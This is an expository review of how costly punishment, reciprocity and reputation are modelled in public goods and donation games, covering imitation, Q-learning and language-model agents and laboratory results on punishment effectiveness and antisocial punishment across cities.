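# Punishment and reciprocity in multi-agent learning: modelling costly punishment, direct reciprocity and reputation in artificial agents

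## The games, the payoffs and the agents that play them

Punishment and reciprocity are two of the ways people sustain cooperation when each would earn more by leaving the cost to others. In costly punishment, a person pays to reduce someone else's earnings. Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to what that partner did earlier, and indirect reciprocity means treating a stranger according to the reputation the stranger earned with other people. Behavioural economists measure these behaviours with paid volunteers, in games simple enough to write in a line of algebra. Researchers in multi-agent learning, the study of artificial agents that adapt alongside one another, run the same games in software and observe what the agents learn to do. Most of this work uses one of two games.

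### The public goods game

Each of n players receives an endowment of y tokens. Player i puts gᵢ of them into a common project and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the project's total and splits it equally, so that every token in the project pays a tokens to each member of the group, including members who put in nothing. A player's earnings for the round are

πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

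The number a is the marginal return. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give the condition that turns this into a dilemma: 0 < a < 1 < na. Because a is below 1, a player who contributes a token gets back less than a token and loses 1 − a, whatever the others do. Because na is above 1, the same token pays the group as a whole more than it cost. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, the best choice against any behaviour by the others, while the group's total is highest when everyone contributes everything. (Some papers state the multiplier r instead of the marginal return; a is r divided by n.)

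Fehr and Gächter used groups of four, 20 tokens and a = 0.4. If every player contributes either all or nothing, the earnings are:

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

If all four players contribute, each earns 32. If one free rides, taking a share without contributing, that player earns 44 and the three contributors earn 24 each. If all four free ride to get the higher payoff, each earns 20.

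The table contains two differences that are easy to confuse. A player who stops contributing always gains 12, which is 0.6 for each of the 20 tokens. In any mixed group, a free rider earns 20 more than a contributor, because both receive the same share of the project but the free rider keeps the whole endowment. If a rises to 0.9, the gain from stopping shrinks to 2, while the gap between free rider and contributor stays at 20. Some artificial agents respond to the gain from stopping and others to the gap between players, and they can behave very differently in the same game.

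Average contributions in laboratory experiments typically start well above zero, even though contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, and then decline over the rounds, according to the review of the evidence in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026). Experiments on punishment add a second stage to each round, in which players see the contributions and may pay to reduce each other's earnings.

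### The donation game

The donation game reduces the problem to two players. A donor can incur a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, with b larger than c. When two players decide simultaneously whether to donate to each other, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn b − c if both donate and 0 if neither does. If only one donates, the donor loses c and the other gains b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs are 4 each, 0 each, or −1 for the donor and 5 for the recipient. Xu, García and Handfield (2019) use this benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 as their default in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, and point out that a special feature of this version of the dilemma is that refusing saves exactly c, regardless of what the other player does.

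The linear public goods game has the same structure with more recipients. Contributing one token costs the contributor 1 − a and gives a to each of the n − 1 others. In the standard case, with n = 4 and a = 0.4, the contributor loses 0.6 and the others gain 1.2 in total, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.

Working out b/c is useful when reading simulations, because payoff tables vary in form and often obscure the ratio. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, paid students 30 cents each for mutual cooperation and 10 cents each for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 40 cents and the cooperator got nothing. This is a donation game with b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, a ratio of 3, plus a flat 10 cents for everyone. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses payoffs of 1 each for mutual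 cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 1.1 for a lone defector against −0.1 for the cooperator. The implied ratio is 11, so a cooperator gives up very little relative to what the other player gains. Cooperation rates from the two games are hard to compare without accounting for this difference in b/c.

### Agents that copy

An agent-based model represents each individual and each interaction between individuals separately in code. *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) contrasts this approach with equation-based models, which work with averages or a single representative agent and often assume an infinite population to keep the mathematics manageable. In the book, an agent has its own variables, such as a strategy and its latest payoff, and instructions it can run, such as playing a game or revising the strategy. As the preface stresses,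 the programmer must spell out every assumption, because a computer cannot run an incompletely specified model. These assumptions include how agents change, which the games themselves do not determine.

The standard answer in evolutionary game theory is imitation. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) sets out the usual procedure. At each step the program picks one agent at random. With a small probability μ, the mutation rate, that agent drops its strategy and draws a new one at random. Otherwise the program picks a role model from the population, and the agent adopts the model's strategy with probability

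p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β · (model's payoff − own payoff)])

When payoffs are equal, the probability of copying is one half. The intensity of selection, β, sets how much the payoff difference matters. At β = 0 the probability is one half whatever the payoffs, while at very high β the agent copies anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the formula from statistical physics because it covers the range from random drift to strict imitation with one parameter.

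Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues tried to measure this rule in people. They placed students in groups of sixteen on a virtual grid, where each played the 30-cent dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds, and recorded when players switched. In the fifteen groups where neighbours stayed the same, players were more likely to switch the further they trailed the highest-earning neighbour who had made the other choice. The best-fitting β was 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros. At that value, the formula gives a player about a 77 percent chance of copying a neighbour who is one euro ahead.

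That value of β depends on the units in which payoffs were measured. In the token game above, a free rider earns 20 more than a contributor, so with β = 1.2 the contributor would be almost certain to copy the free rider. A modeller who borrows a measured β therefore has to rescale it to the payoffs in the new game.

Models and people differ most in their mutation rates. Some of the students had four neighbours who had all acted as they had, so there was nobody different to imitate. Cooperators in that position still switched 28 percent of the time (based on only 45 cases) and defectors 25 percent (based on 1,400). *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) reports a second experiment in which such spontaneous switching fell over time but stayed substantial. By comparison, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, test mutation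 rates from 0.001 to 0.1, and Xu and colleagues assume mutation so rare that the population never holds more than two strategies at once. The review *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* (2023) comments on theorists' attention to low rates.

The amount of random switching can change a model's results. In many models, cooperators on a grid survive by clustering together. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues found no stable clusters among their students, and no significant difference in overall cooperation between fixed neighbours and neighbours reshuffled every round. When they simulated imitators who switched at random as often as the students did, the difference nearly vanished in the simulation too. The measured rate of 25 percent includes everything that copying fails to explain, so some of it may be deliberate. A student surrounded by cooperators, for example, may defect because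 the opportunity is obvious.

Imitation is also biased towards defection. Foster and colleagues consider a population that plays a public goods game as one group. All players receive the same shared return, so the difference between two players' payoffs depends only on what they contributed, and the marginal return has no effect on agents that use the formula above. Foster and colleagues also prove that in any two-action game where every defector out-earns every cooperator, rules of this kind cannot produce a long-run share of cooperators above one half, which is the share blind chance would produce. This limit applies even when a is above 1 and contributing would raise the contributor's own payoff, because imitators only see that free riders earn more. Once the population plays in several groups, the condition fails because contributors in a good group can out-earn free riders in a bad one.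 It also fails if fines push free riders' earnings below those of contributors.

### Agents that learn from their own rewards

A reinforcement learner ignores what others earn and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its own reward. The version most common in this literature is Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe and analyse. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation s and a column for each move m. In a public goods game the situation might be what the others contributed last round, and the move is the agent's own contribution. The entry Q(s, m) estimates the total future reward from making that move in that situation. After each round the program revises one entry:

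new Q(s, m) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, m) + α · [π + γ · max Q(s′, m′)]

Here π is the payoff just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′, m′) is the largest entry in the row for s′ over all available moves m′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far new experience overwrites the old estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards. The agent usually chooses the move with the highest entry in the current row, but with a small probability ε it picks a move at random. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) treats ε as the counterpart of the mutation rate in imitation models.

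Zhao and colleagues use α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Suppose an entry stands at 200, the value of 20 tokens a round forever at that discount factor. If the agent then earns 32 tokens and the best entry in the next row is also 200, the revised entry is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × (32 + 0.9 × 200), or 201.2. One excellent round raises the estimate by only 0.6%, so Zhao and colleagues run their simulations for at least ten million steps before recording anything, whereas Fehr and Gächter's participants played ten rounds under each set of rules.

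Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values for a single agent if the world's rules of change stay fixed, the agent keeps trying every move in every situation indefinitely, and the learning rate shrinks over time in a particular way. In a group of Q-learners, the rules don't stay fixed for any agent because the others are also changing, and a constant α of 0.1 doesn't shrink. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee where such a group will settle, which can depend on the settings. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that a strong weight on the future, little exploration and a small learning rate all favoured cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two learners of this family.

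*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared imitation with Q-learning in the game itself and found cooperation more likely to emerge among Q-learners. Xu and colleagues suggest that the choice between the two matters little, citing earlier theory that they behave alike in the long run, but the direct comparison deserves more weight here. Judging by the payoff table, one reason for the difference may be that an imitator responds to the gap of 20, while a Q-learner responds to the consequences of its own moves.

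### Agents that answer a prompt

A language-model agent chooses its moves in reply to a text prompt, without a strategy variable or a table. The modeller's program writes the prompt, which contains the rules, the payoffs, a persona and usually the history of play. The agent's behaviour can change from round to round because the prompt changes, while the model's parameters stay the same.

This saves the modeller from coding each social tendency by hand, but it adds choices about presentation that can change the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Every persona described a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, and the personas differed only in layout, which was plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, changing the layout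 changed the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, over 30 runs per condition. The same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point.

### Which numbers experiments can supply

The parameters in all these models fall into three kinds. Group size, endowment, marginal return, b and c, and the number of rounds are rules of the game. How much an agent cares about others' earnings, or how closely it matches their contributions, is a trait of the agent. β, μ, α, γ and ε are settings of the learning process, and in language-model simulations the wording and layout of the prompt also belong to this third kind. *Social preferences in the public goods game* (2023) separates the agents' traits from the learning process. Its agents have weights on several social motives that together define their reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the play that suits those weights.

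A modeller can copy the rules of a laboratory game exactly, because the experimenter sets them. Participants' traits can be measured, within limits, usually with the strategy method, in which each participant states in advance how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. Because participants answer before playing any rounds, learning during the game can't affect their answers.

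The settings of the learning process are the hardest to observe. The grid experiments came closest, for β and μ, but even those estimates assume that people imitate. Experimenters can see what participants contribute, but not any values they have learned. In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) collected 4,000 decisions in four-person games and fitted three models to them. One was a fixed rule under which people contribute more if the others did, and more still if they themselves did so last time. The other two were reinforcement-learning models without that rule. All three explained the data from the public goods game about equally well. The same behaviour can therefore enter a simulation as a trait or as a product of learning, and a modeller who includes both risks counting it twice.

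Hausladen and colleagues inferred the rewards that would explain 50,390 public goods decisions by 2,938 people, assuming that people are imperfect Q-learners. They identified a type they call Switchers, who flip between cooperative and selfish intentions almost at random. The grouping is loose, with about a quarter of participants in the ten-round games closer to another type than to their own. Switchers made up 41 percent of players in seven-round games, 34 percent in ten-round games, 10 percent in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games. Their smaller share in longer games suggests that switching is more likely an early stage of learning than a fixed trait.

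## Costly punishment and the price of a fine

In the basic public goods game, a contributor can only respond to a free rider by contributing less, which also hurts the other contributors. Costly punishment gives players a way to respond to one person. In the second stage of a round, a player may assign punishment points to any other member, and each point costs the punisher a fee and takes a fine from the target. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, use the simplest version, in which the fee is one token per point and the fine is e tokens:

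πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) − (points i assigns) − e · (points i receives)

The number e is the punishment effectiveness, the fine divided by the fee. Removing one token from somebody else therefore costs 1/e tokens.

In the standard four-player game with one free rider, the free rider has 44 tokens before punishment and each contributor has 24. If e = 3 and each contributor spends two tokens to assign two points, the free rider loses 18 tokens and finishes with 26, while each contributor finishes with 22. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so the punishment makes free riding the worse choice.

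### Why selfish players should never pay

Suppose that all players care only about their own earnings, that they all know this about each other, and that the game lasts ten rounds. In round ten, assigning a punishment point costs a token and can't influence later play, so nobody does it. Players foresee this and contribute nothing in that round, just as they would without a punishment stage. Because nothing that happens in round nine can change this, punishment in round nine is equally useless. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so nobody contributes or punishes at any point in the game.

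This argument does not depend on the value of e. As Nikiforakis and Normann point out, there are other equilibria in which players contribute because they fear punishment, and a higher e makes the threat harsher. But those equilibria depend on threats that a selfish player would not carry out when the time came. The standard theory therefore predicts that neither adding a punishment stage nor changing the size of the fine will affect contributions.

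### The first experiment

Fehr and Gächter tested the first prediction with 112 students. Forty played as partners, in ten groups that stayed together. The other 72 played as strangers, in sessions of 24, and the computer reshuffled them into new groups every round. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The order varied between sessions, and the students learned about the second ten rounds only after finishing the first ten. The computer also shuffled the order in which it displayed the others' contributions, so that partners couldn't follow one person's record from round to round.

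| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, final round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Strangers | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the partners contributed their whole endowment. Strangers contributed far more than they did without punishment, but never settled on a common level. Their most common contribution in the final round was 15 tokens, which only 14 percent of them chose.

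Partners might pay to punish someone in the hope of recovering the money when that person contributes more next time. Strangers have almost no chance of recovering it. To remove even that small chance, Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which no participant met anyone twice under the same rules. Contributions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary strangers, and people still punished in the last round. The prospect of recovering the money therefore can't be the only reason people pay to fine others.

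Partners who received punishment points after contributing less than their endowment raised their contribution in the next round in 89 percent of cases, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. Strangers did so in 78 percent of cases, with an average increase of 3.8 tokens.

The fee and the fine in this experiment did not follow the linear formula. Each point removed 10 percent of the target's earnings from the contribution stage, down to a minimum of zero, and the fee rose faster than the number of points:

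| Points assigned to one player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee in tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Under these rules, e depends on the target's earnings and on how many people punish. The first point assigned to a lone free rider with 44 tokens removes 4.4 tokens for a fee of one. The same point removes 2 tokens from someone who has earned 20. If one contributor assigns six points to the free rider, that contributor pays 12 tokens to remove 26.4, so e is 2.2. If three contributors assign two points each, they pay 6 tokens in total for the same fine, and e is 4.4. Punishment therefore removes more per token spent when several people share it and when it falls on high earners, who in this game are usually the free riders.

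Nikiforakis and Normann cite an estimate that effectiveness averaged four in this experiment. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* fits the same model to this experiment and two others, and treats the percentage rule used here as approximately equal to the constant factor used in those two. This approximation is reasonable for reproducing average contributions, but a simulation that uses it omits the discount for shared punishment.

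Fehr and Gächter dropped the schedule in their next experiment on the subject, published in 2002. Each unit spent on punishment removed three units from the target, regardless of the target's earnings or how much the punisher had already spent. Punishment again raised cooperation significantly. This 1:3 rule has since become a common default, and *When Punishment Pays* describes a fee of 1 and a fine of 3 as "typical economic experiment values". An experiment that uses only one value of e can't show how much the result depends on e.

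### Changing the effectiveness

Nikiforakis and Normann tested the second prediction by varying only e. They recruited 120 people and assigned 24 to each of five treatments: no punishment, or punishment with e equal to 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each treatment had six groups of four, which stayed together for ten rounds of the standard game.

| Treatment | Contribution, all rounds | Contribution, rounds 6–10 | Trend | Earnings per round, all rounds | Earnings per round, rounds 6–10 |
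|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 1.9 | falls | 22.8 | 21.1 |
| e = 1 | 8.1 | 6.5 | falls | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| e = 2 | 11.8 | 11.4 | flat | 23.9 | 25.3 |
| e = 3 | 15.9 | 17.4 | rises | 26.2 | 29.1 |
| e = 4 | 17.0 | 17.9 | rises | 28.1 | 29.1 |

Contributions in round one were between 40 and 63 percent of the endowment, with no significant difference between treatments, but they diverged from round two. In the last two rounds, players without punishment contributed nothing in 79 percent of their choices, compared with 40 percent at e = 1, 23 percent at e = 2, 2 percent at e = 3 and 6 percent at e = 4. The share of players contributing everything was 2 percent without punishment and 75 percent at e = 4.

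Earnings followed more slowly, because punishment destroys tokens. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total in this game, and each punishment point subtracts 1 + e. At e = 1, the extra contributions were worth about 2.0 tokens per player per round, while fees and fines used up 2.5, so these groups earned slightly less than groups that couldn't punish. At e = 4, the extra contributions were worth 7.4 tokens, and punishment used up 2.1. In cumulative earnings, groups at e = 4 overtook the groups without punishment in round four, and groups at e = 3 did so in round seven. Groups at e = 2 overtook them only in the last two rounds, and groups at e = 1 never did. The gain over all ten rounds was statistically significant only at e = 3 and e = 4.

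Groups differed widely around these averages. In rounds 6–10, average contributions exceeded 15 tokens in one of the six groups at e = 1, two at e = 2, and five at both e = 3 and e = 4. The flat trend at e = 2 combines two groups at or near full contribution with two that had fallen below 5 tokens. A higher e seems to improve a group's chances of reaching high cooperation, rather than raising every group's contributions by the same amount. A modeller who calibrates only to the average of 11.4 could reproduce it with simulated groups that all contribute close to that amount, and so miss the split between high and low contributors. Six groups per treatment are too few to distinguish e = 3 from e = 4.

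### People buy less when it costs more

The effect of e on contributions depends on how much punishment people buy. In the first five rounds, the 24 participants in each treatment bought 230 points at e = 1, 193 at e = 2, 163 at e = 3 and 70 at e = 4. Each point removed e tokens from another participant, so the totals removed were 230, 386, 489 and 280 tokens. From e = 1 to e = 3, spending fell by 29 percent while the damage more than doubled.

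Economists would call this a downward-sloping demand curve, because people remove more tokens when each removed token costs less. The drop at e = 4 may not be an exception, since groups in that treatment contributed more and so had less reason to punish. Nikiforakis and Normann tried to separate the effect of price from that of contributions with a regression that controls for how far the target's contribution fell below the other members' average. Damage still rose with e up to about 3 and then levelled off.

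Anderson and Putterman ran a cleaner test in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?* by drawing the price of punishment at random for each player in each round, so the price was unrelated to how well the group was cooperating. Players bought less punishment when their price was higher.

Participants still bought punishment at unfavourable prices, though. At e = 1, a point costs the punisher as much as it costs the target, so it can't narrow the gap between their earnings. Yet participants bought more points in that treatment than in any other.

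Nikiforakis and Normann changed only the fine. Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied the fee and the fine separately and drew on a much broader range of participants than the usual students. Cooperation lasted only when the fee was low and the fine was high, and the ratio between the two strongly affected how people punished. These results agree with the London results on contributions but not on earnings. Egas and Riedl found that earnings were lowest where punishment sustained cooperation, because punishment destroyed more than the additional contributions created.

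### Where the threshold comes from

Contributions in the London experiment changed from flat to rising between e = 2 and e = 3. A simple explanation is that people will spend a token or two to punish a free rider, but not four. Free riding gains a player 12 tokens, so cancelling the gain takes 12/e punishment points: 12 at e = 1, 6 at e = 2, 4 at e = 3 and 3 at e = 4. If three contributors split the cost equally, each spends 4 tokens at e = 1 but only 1 token at e = 4. Free riding would then be profitable at low e and unprofitable at high e.

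The group data from Nikiforakis and Normann allow a rough check. Every token that a player keeps back saves that player 0.6. Adding up these savings over all players and comparing them with all the fines shows how much of the gain from holding back punishment took away:

| e | Points that cancel the gain of 12 | Fee for each of three contributors | Fines as a share of gains, rounds 1–5 | Fines as a share of gains, rounds 6–10 |
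|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4.0 | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 69% | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 120% | 62% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 100% | 86% |

In the first half of the game, fines took back less than players gained at e = 1 and e = 2, and at least as much at e = 3 and e = 4. The trend also changes between e = 2 and e = 3. The comparison probably overstates the deterrent somewhat, because some fines fell on people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more (antisocial punishment).

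Fehr and Gächter's data fit the same account. Each token by which a member fell short of the others' average drew about 0.42 additional punishment points among partners and about 0.24 among strangers. At typical earnings in each condition, withholding a token saved 0.6 tokens but cost a partner roughly 1.3 tokens in punishment and a stranger roughly 0.65. Partners had a clear reason to contribute more, and their contributions rose to nearly the full amount. Strangers came close to breaking even, and their average contribution stayed near 12 tokens.

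But the explanation is incomplete. In rounds 6–10, players lost less to fines than they gained in all four treatments, but contributions at e = 3 and e = 4 stayed high. Players must have been responding to the fines they expected as well as those they received. Fehr and Gächter saw the same effect in the sessions where punishment came second, when contributions jumped in the first round under the new rules, before anyone had been punished. They argued that learning models with purely selfish, backward-looking agents can't produce such a jump, because those agents have no experience of punishment to learn from.

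Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) isolated the role of expectations in *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*. Participants could punish as usual, but nobody learned whether they had been fined until all ten rounds were over. Fear of punishment supported cooperation as well as observed punishment can. The break-even calculation should therefore use the fine a player expects. However, players don't seem to base their initial expectations on that calculation, because contributions in round one of the London experiment did not differ with e.

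Egas and Riedl's explanation concerns smaller offences. They found that the amount of free riding that goes unpunished could alone account for the effect of punishment on cooperation. The figure of 12 tokens applies to someone who contributes nothing. If fines are so expensive to impose that people ignore a shortfall of 5 tokens, everyone can save 3 tokens a round without risk, and contributions can fall even if nobody free rides completely. This is compatible with the break-even account and helps explain why cooperation declines gradually at low e.

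Neither account explains why people pay to punish. A modeller has to build that willingness into the agents or find a learning process that produces it. Given that willingness, the arithmetic locates the threshold fairly well, and it implies that e = 3 is not special. With a = 0.75 and the same endowment, a free rider would gain only 5 tokens. Five points would cancel that gain at e = 1, compared with four points at e = 3 in the standard game, so much weaker fines might be enough.

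The threshold should also depend on how the agents learn. For imitators, punishment has to close the gap of 20 tokens between a free rider and a contributor. If three contributors share the fees equally, the number of points P that does so satisfies

P · (e − 1/3) = 20

The 1/3 appears because each point also costs the average contributor a third of a token. The solution is 30 points at e = 1, 12 at e = 2, 7.5 at e = 3 and about 5.5 at e = 4. Imitators need roughly twice as much punishment as 12/e gives, and two and a half times as much at e = 1. Fines that would deter a player who compares the consequences of its own moves may still let a population of imitators drift towards free riding.

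### Converting a model's fee and fine into e

A simulation can be compared with these experiments through the ratio e, which is what the target loses divided by what the punisher pays for the same act. Papers use the letters p and q in opposite ways. *When Punishment Pays* writes p for the fee and q for the fine, so e = q/p. *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs* (Vukov, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2013) writes q for the cost of punishing and reports its results by the ratio q/p, which is 1/e. When q/p is 3, the punisher therefore pays a third of what the target loses in the first model and three times what the target loses in the second. In *Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons*, the fine is β and the fee is γ, so e = β/γ. This β is unrelated to the β used for the intensity of selection in imitation models.

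When the rules make e vary, as in Fehr and Gächter's schedule, dividing total fines by total fees gives an average e for the whole run. This average can hide how the punishment works. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025), for example, groups of ten played a public goods game in which the effectiveness of punishment depended on how many members chose to punish. An agent in that game has to consider whether others will also punish, which a constant e cannot represent.

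The ratio also stops being a useful measure when punishing costs nothing or brings a profit. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment in which some punishers received a bonus for removing money from another player, which makes the fee negative. Profitable punishment made cooperation less stable, whereas a very large e would suggest the opposite.

Even an accurate e does not show how large the fine is. Laboratory participants can assign as many points as they think an offence deserves, within their budget, but many simulated agents can only choose whether to impose a fixed fine. A model with a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.3 has e = 3, but it would take 40 such fines to cancel a gain of 12 tokens from free riding. *Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons* gives another reason to keep both the fee and the fine, since its analysis suggests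 that they have different effects on the point at which cooperation starts to evolve.

Dividing the fee and the fine by the gain from free riding keeps punishment on the same scale across games. That gain is (1 − a) · y in the public goods game and c in the donation game. In the standard game with e = 3, one punishment point has a fee of 1/12 of the gain and a fine of 3/12. The equivalent in a donation game with c = 1 is a fee of about 0.08 and a fine of 0.25, so a punisher would need four points to make a single refusal unprofitable.

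## Who gets punished, and for what

Besides a fee and a fine, a simulated punisher needs a rule for choosing targets. The simplest rule is to fine anyone who free rides, but people are less consistent. Most spend more on punishing someone the further that person's contribution falls below their own, but some also punish people who contributed as much as they did or more. A modeller can represent both patterns with a targeting function, which gives a player's expected spending on punishing another member as a function of the difference between their contributions.

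Deterrence depends more on how steeply expected fines fall as a player contributes more than on the overall level of fines. A player gains by contributing one more token only if doing so reduces their expected fines by more than the 0.6 tokens it costs. If high contributors are fined as much as low contributors, punishment makes everyone poorer without giving anyone a reason to contribute.

### Sixteen cities

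Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, from Boston and Zurich to Minsk, Muscat and Chengdu. Groups of four stayed together and played the standard game with e = 3 for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, each player could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Participants saw what the others had contributed but never learned who had punished them.

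In Boston, participants spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing each member who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens punishing each member who had contributed 11 to 20 tokens less. These averages include people who spent nothing. Punishment of free riders differed only slightly between cities, but antisocial punishment, which targets people who matched or exceeded the punisher's own contribution, differed enormously. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in some other cities it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. Muscat, Athens and Riyadh had the most.

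| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the endowment in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. In five of the 16 cities, the punishment stage did not significantly change contributions.

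Fines also changed behaviour less in some cities than in others. For each city, Herrmann and colleagues estimated how much below-average contributors raised their next contribution for each punishment point they received. The rank correlation between this response and the city's level of antisocial punishment was −0.87. One explanation is that low contributors who expect fines either way gain little by contributing more. Another is that people in some cities felt less ashamed when others punished them. A correlation across 16 cities can't distinguish between these explanations, but antisocial punishment was also associated with lower contributions when groups within the same city were compared. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment went with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower, while a point of free-rider punishment went with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher.

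Andrews (2024) reanalysed these data in *Who punishes?*, using the target's own contribution instead of its distance from the punisher's. In most cities, each extra token a player contributed reduced spending on punishing that player by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens. If that figure applies to each punisher separately, then with three punishers and e = 3, contributing an extra token reduced the fine by 0.45 to 0.9 tokens and cost the player 0.6 tokens. In Riyadh and Muscat, the relationship was not significant, so contributing more gave players no reliable protection. Andrews also found that free riders were about as likely as contributors to punish in many cities, and that they too punished other free riders more than full contributors. A model in which only contributors punish therefore leaves out much of the punishment that real players carry out.

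The definition of antisocial punishment covers some odd cases. If everyone in a group contributes 20 tokens, any punishment is antisocial. Someone who contributed 2 tokens also punishes antisocially by fining someone who contributed 3, even if the other two members contributed 20. Some researchers compare the target with the group average instead, and a reanalysis of the 16-city data done this way gave similar results.

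### Comparisons across more experiments

Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 83 estimates of the effect of punishment on contributions, from 7,361 participants in 18 countries. On average, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after a correction for missing studies with weak results. Country averages ranged from slightly below zero in Greece and Saudi Arabia to 2.14 in Australia, with Russia at about zero and Switzerland at 1.04. Punishment worked better in countries where more people say that most others can be trusted. But trust alone explained only 11 percent of the variation, and punishment had no benefit in Saudi Arabia, where trust was high.

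This evidence is only partly independent of the 16-city experiment, which provides the only estimate for ten of the 18 countries. The country averages also mix different designs. Six of the seven Russian estimates come from single-round games, with effects from −0.17 to 0.18, while the Russian groups in the ten-round experiment showed an effect of 0.39. Swiss effects were about 0.3 in single-round games, but 1.2 and 1.9 in the two Swiss samples of the ten-round experiment. The effect is larger in Switzerland than in Russia in both designs, but a country's overall average is the wrong target for fitting a ten-round simulation.

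Differences in who gets punished may also depend on whether the game is repeated. *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) compared single-round games in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. American and British participants contributed more, mostly because they expected others to contribute more, but punishment was similar in all four countries.

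### Why people punish contributors

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely motive in most of the cities they studied. High contributors are the most likely to punish low contributors, so a low contributor who has been punished can guess who did it. Participants who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next, even after controlling for contributions. This effect was clearly significant in seven cities, weakly significant in two and not significant in the other seven.

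A low contributor can also retaliate in advance. In the usual experiment, everyone chooses punishments simultaneously, so a player who expects a fine can't wait to see it before responding in that round. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) studied a game with many possible punishment stages, where players don't need to retaliate in advance. They found no evidence of antisocial punishment in the first stage, and infer that most antisocial punishment in ordinary experiments is pre-emptive retaliation.

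Retaliation of either kind can't explain why people punish cooperators who have no power to punish them, as some did in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024). Participants played an online prisoner's dilemma with a new, computer-controlled partner in each round, and could spend up to three points on punishment, each of which removed ten points from the partner. In the first experiment (544 participants), partners who cooperated always punished participants who defected. In the second (495 participants), partners could not punish, but some defectors still punished cooperators.

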